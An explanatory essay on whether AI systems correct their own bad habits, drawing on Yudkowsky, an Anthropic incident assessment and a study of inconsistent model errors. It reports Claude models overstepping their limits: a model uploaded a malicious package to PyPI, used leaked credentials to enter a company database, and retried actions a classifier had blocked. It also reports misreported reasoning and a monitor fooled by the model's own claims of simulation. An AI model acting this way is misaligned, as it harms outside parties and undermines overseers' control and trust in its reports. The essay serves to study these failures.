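1. A habit that ignores the context interferes with the AI's own goals.
2. An AI that can foresee such an error will therefore try to prevent it, and will get better at this as it becomes more intelligent.
3. Many harmless errors will appear before a disastrous one, so its programmers will have warning.

The AI could record why it adopted each shortcut and drop the shortcut when the reason no longer applies. It could also predict its own behaviour and quickly check actions that a person would take by reflex.

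Whether an AI would prevent its own bad habits depends heavily on its design. Yudkowsky had in mind a system that compares actions with explicit goals and can inspect and change its own workings. A purely reactive system can't foresee anything. The adding machine that reaches 69 instead of 67 has no process that could detect the mistake. Language models can discuss their mistakes, but they don't have reliable access to the causes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, gave a false account of how it had added two numbers. A system that misreports how it reached an answer would have trouble keeping track of its shortcuts.

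Yudkowsky also allowed one serious exception, when habit affects the AI's decisions about changing its own goals, because the habit may then damage the process that should correct the error.

The claim that small errors come first rests partly on arithmetic. If one fault causes a harmless error in one task in 1,000 and a disaster in one in a million, the chance that the disaster comes first is about one in 1,000. The goblins in ChatGPT fit this pattern, because they exposed a flaw in training while the consequences were only silly. But the calculation applies only if the harmless errors and the disaster share a cause. Strange metaphors from a chatbot, for example, give no warning of a fault in how a car classifies collisions. A fault that occurs only with a rare combination of inputs may also have no mild form. Yudkowsky described a worst case of this kind, in which an early error wrecks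 the goal system after the AI can hide the problem but before it can find and repair it.

### Models told that the internet was a simulation

The incidents in Anthropic's assessment are a more direct test of both claims. In these exercises, four Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Each model broke into real systems during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours.

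Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model noticed signs that PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, was real, and wrote that uploading a malicious package there would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and uploaded the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all security companies' scanners. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter that company's database.

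Anthropic showed each piece of evidence in isolation to fresh copies of the model, which correctly judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified such signs in only 1 per cent of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and did not address the question in the rest.

Researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the system was real. At one point in the incident, this evidence led the model to write that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It still went outside the exercise in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. The model abandoned its original route to PyPI in every replay only when a line of output plainly stated that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to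 upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

In another test, a user's message reminded the model to stay within the systems named in its task. The reminder's effect faded quickly as the model kept working.

| Model's turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which it stopped (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 40 |
| No reminder | 0 |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the model's biased reading of the evidence. It resembles the habit of answering "six", except that it formed within a single session. It may arise because the model predicts its next words partly from what it has already written, and much of that text treated the internet as simulated, but Anthropic did not establish the mechanism. Its tools for examining the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write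 down.

These results count against the claim that a capable AI will prevent such errors. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence and had said the action would be wrong if the target was real, but it never systematically tested whether the target was real. An internal research model ran such tests and still reached the wrong conclusion. When researchers later suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time. It had stopped attacking one company after recognising the name, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten turns only 5.5 per cent of the time.

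The claim that small errors come first held up better, but the warning was not enough. Anthropic had reported milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier models. After the incidents, it also found that in about one in 4,000 training episodes, Mythos 5 had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Until then, the company had not been tracking biased reasoning closely. Its tests before release gave no warning of anything so severe, because it had never tried a security exercise that both gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

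A check is less useful if it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the system it checks. A monitor that reads records afterwards flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it used the model's statements about a simulation and classified the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the records, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

Newer models did better in artificial versions of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Mythos 5. The program running these tests was set up to provoke harmful actions, so the figures don't measure how often such actions would occur in ordinary use. The newer models took them only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

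### Do reasoning models fail consistently?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". For a single programming test that a model either passes or fails, the calculation looks like this:

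| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more inconsistent, although average accuracy was similar.

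Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

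Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal, but their measure supports only part of this. A deterministic reflex has no variance, so the adding machine's mistake at 61 would count as pure bias even though the machine has no goal. Consistent errors are therefore weak evidence of a goal. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers warn that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. The models they tested are now well behind the best available.

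Combining attempts reduces inconsistency. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. This works for questions but rarely for actions in the world, because a system usually can't repeat an action, such as deleting a file, and average the results.

A model can also persist in harmful behaviour, as Mythos 5 did in its long run. It took 1,881 actions, nearly all in pursuit of its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign of any other goal. Whether a model starts down a harmful path can be unpredictable, even if it persists once it has started. In 75 per cent of replays, the internal research model concluded that the internet was simulated.

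### The advantage of having no long plans

A reactive system does not resist correction unless its designer or its training has given it a response to interference. A thermostat with crossed wires will overheat a house, but it will not stop an electrician from turning it off. By contrast, when PyPI's registration page required an email address, Mythos 5 tried many providers, looked for a phone number, and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

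Yudkowsky argued that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and becoming more capable, are useful for almost any lasting goal. A planner can derive these aims even if nobody intended them, and a planner with a bad goal may then resist correction. He did not think this inevitable, because a planner has no reason to pursue such an aim when it conflicts with the goal it serves. A system that never predicts the results of its actions can't derive such aims, though training could still give it habits with similar effects.

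Reactive systems can go badly wrong without planning anything, as the two book-pricing programs did. If a reactive system controls a dangerous machine, one bad response may be enough to cause harm. But someone who notices the problem can usually stop it with a simple measure, such as a maximum price or an off switch, because the system will not plan a way around it.

The comparison with a reactive system such as a thermostat is less clear for language models that work as agents, because their written plans stay in the text and guide hundreds of later actions. An agent can therefore carry a bad association into a long plan. When Anthropic simulated Claude Code's classifier blocking Mythos 5's actions, the model often tried similar actions by another route, which a thermostat would not do. These attempts were simple, and the classifier blocked them too.
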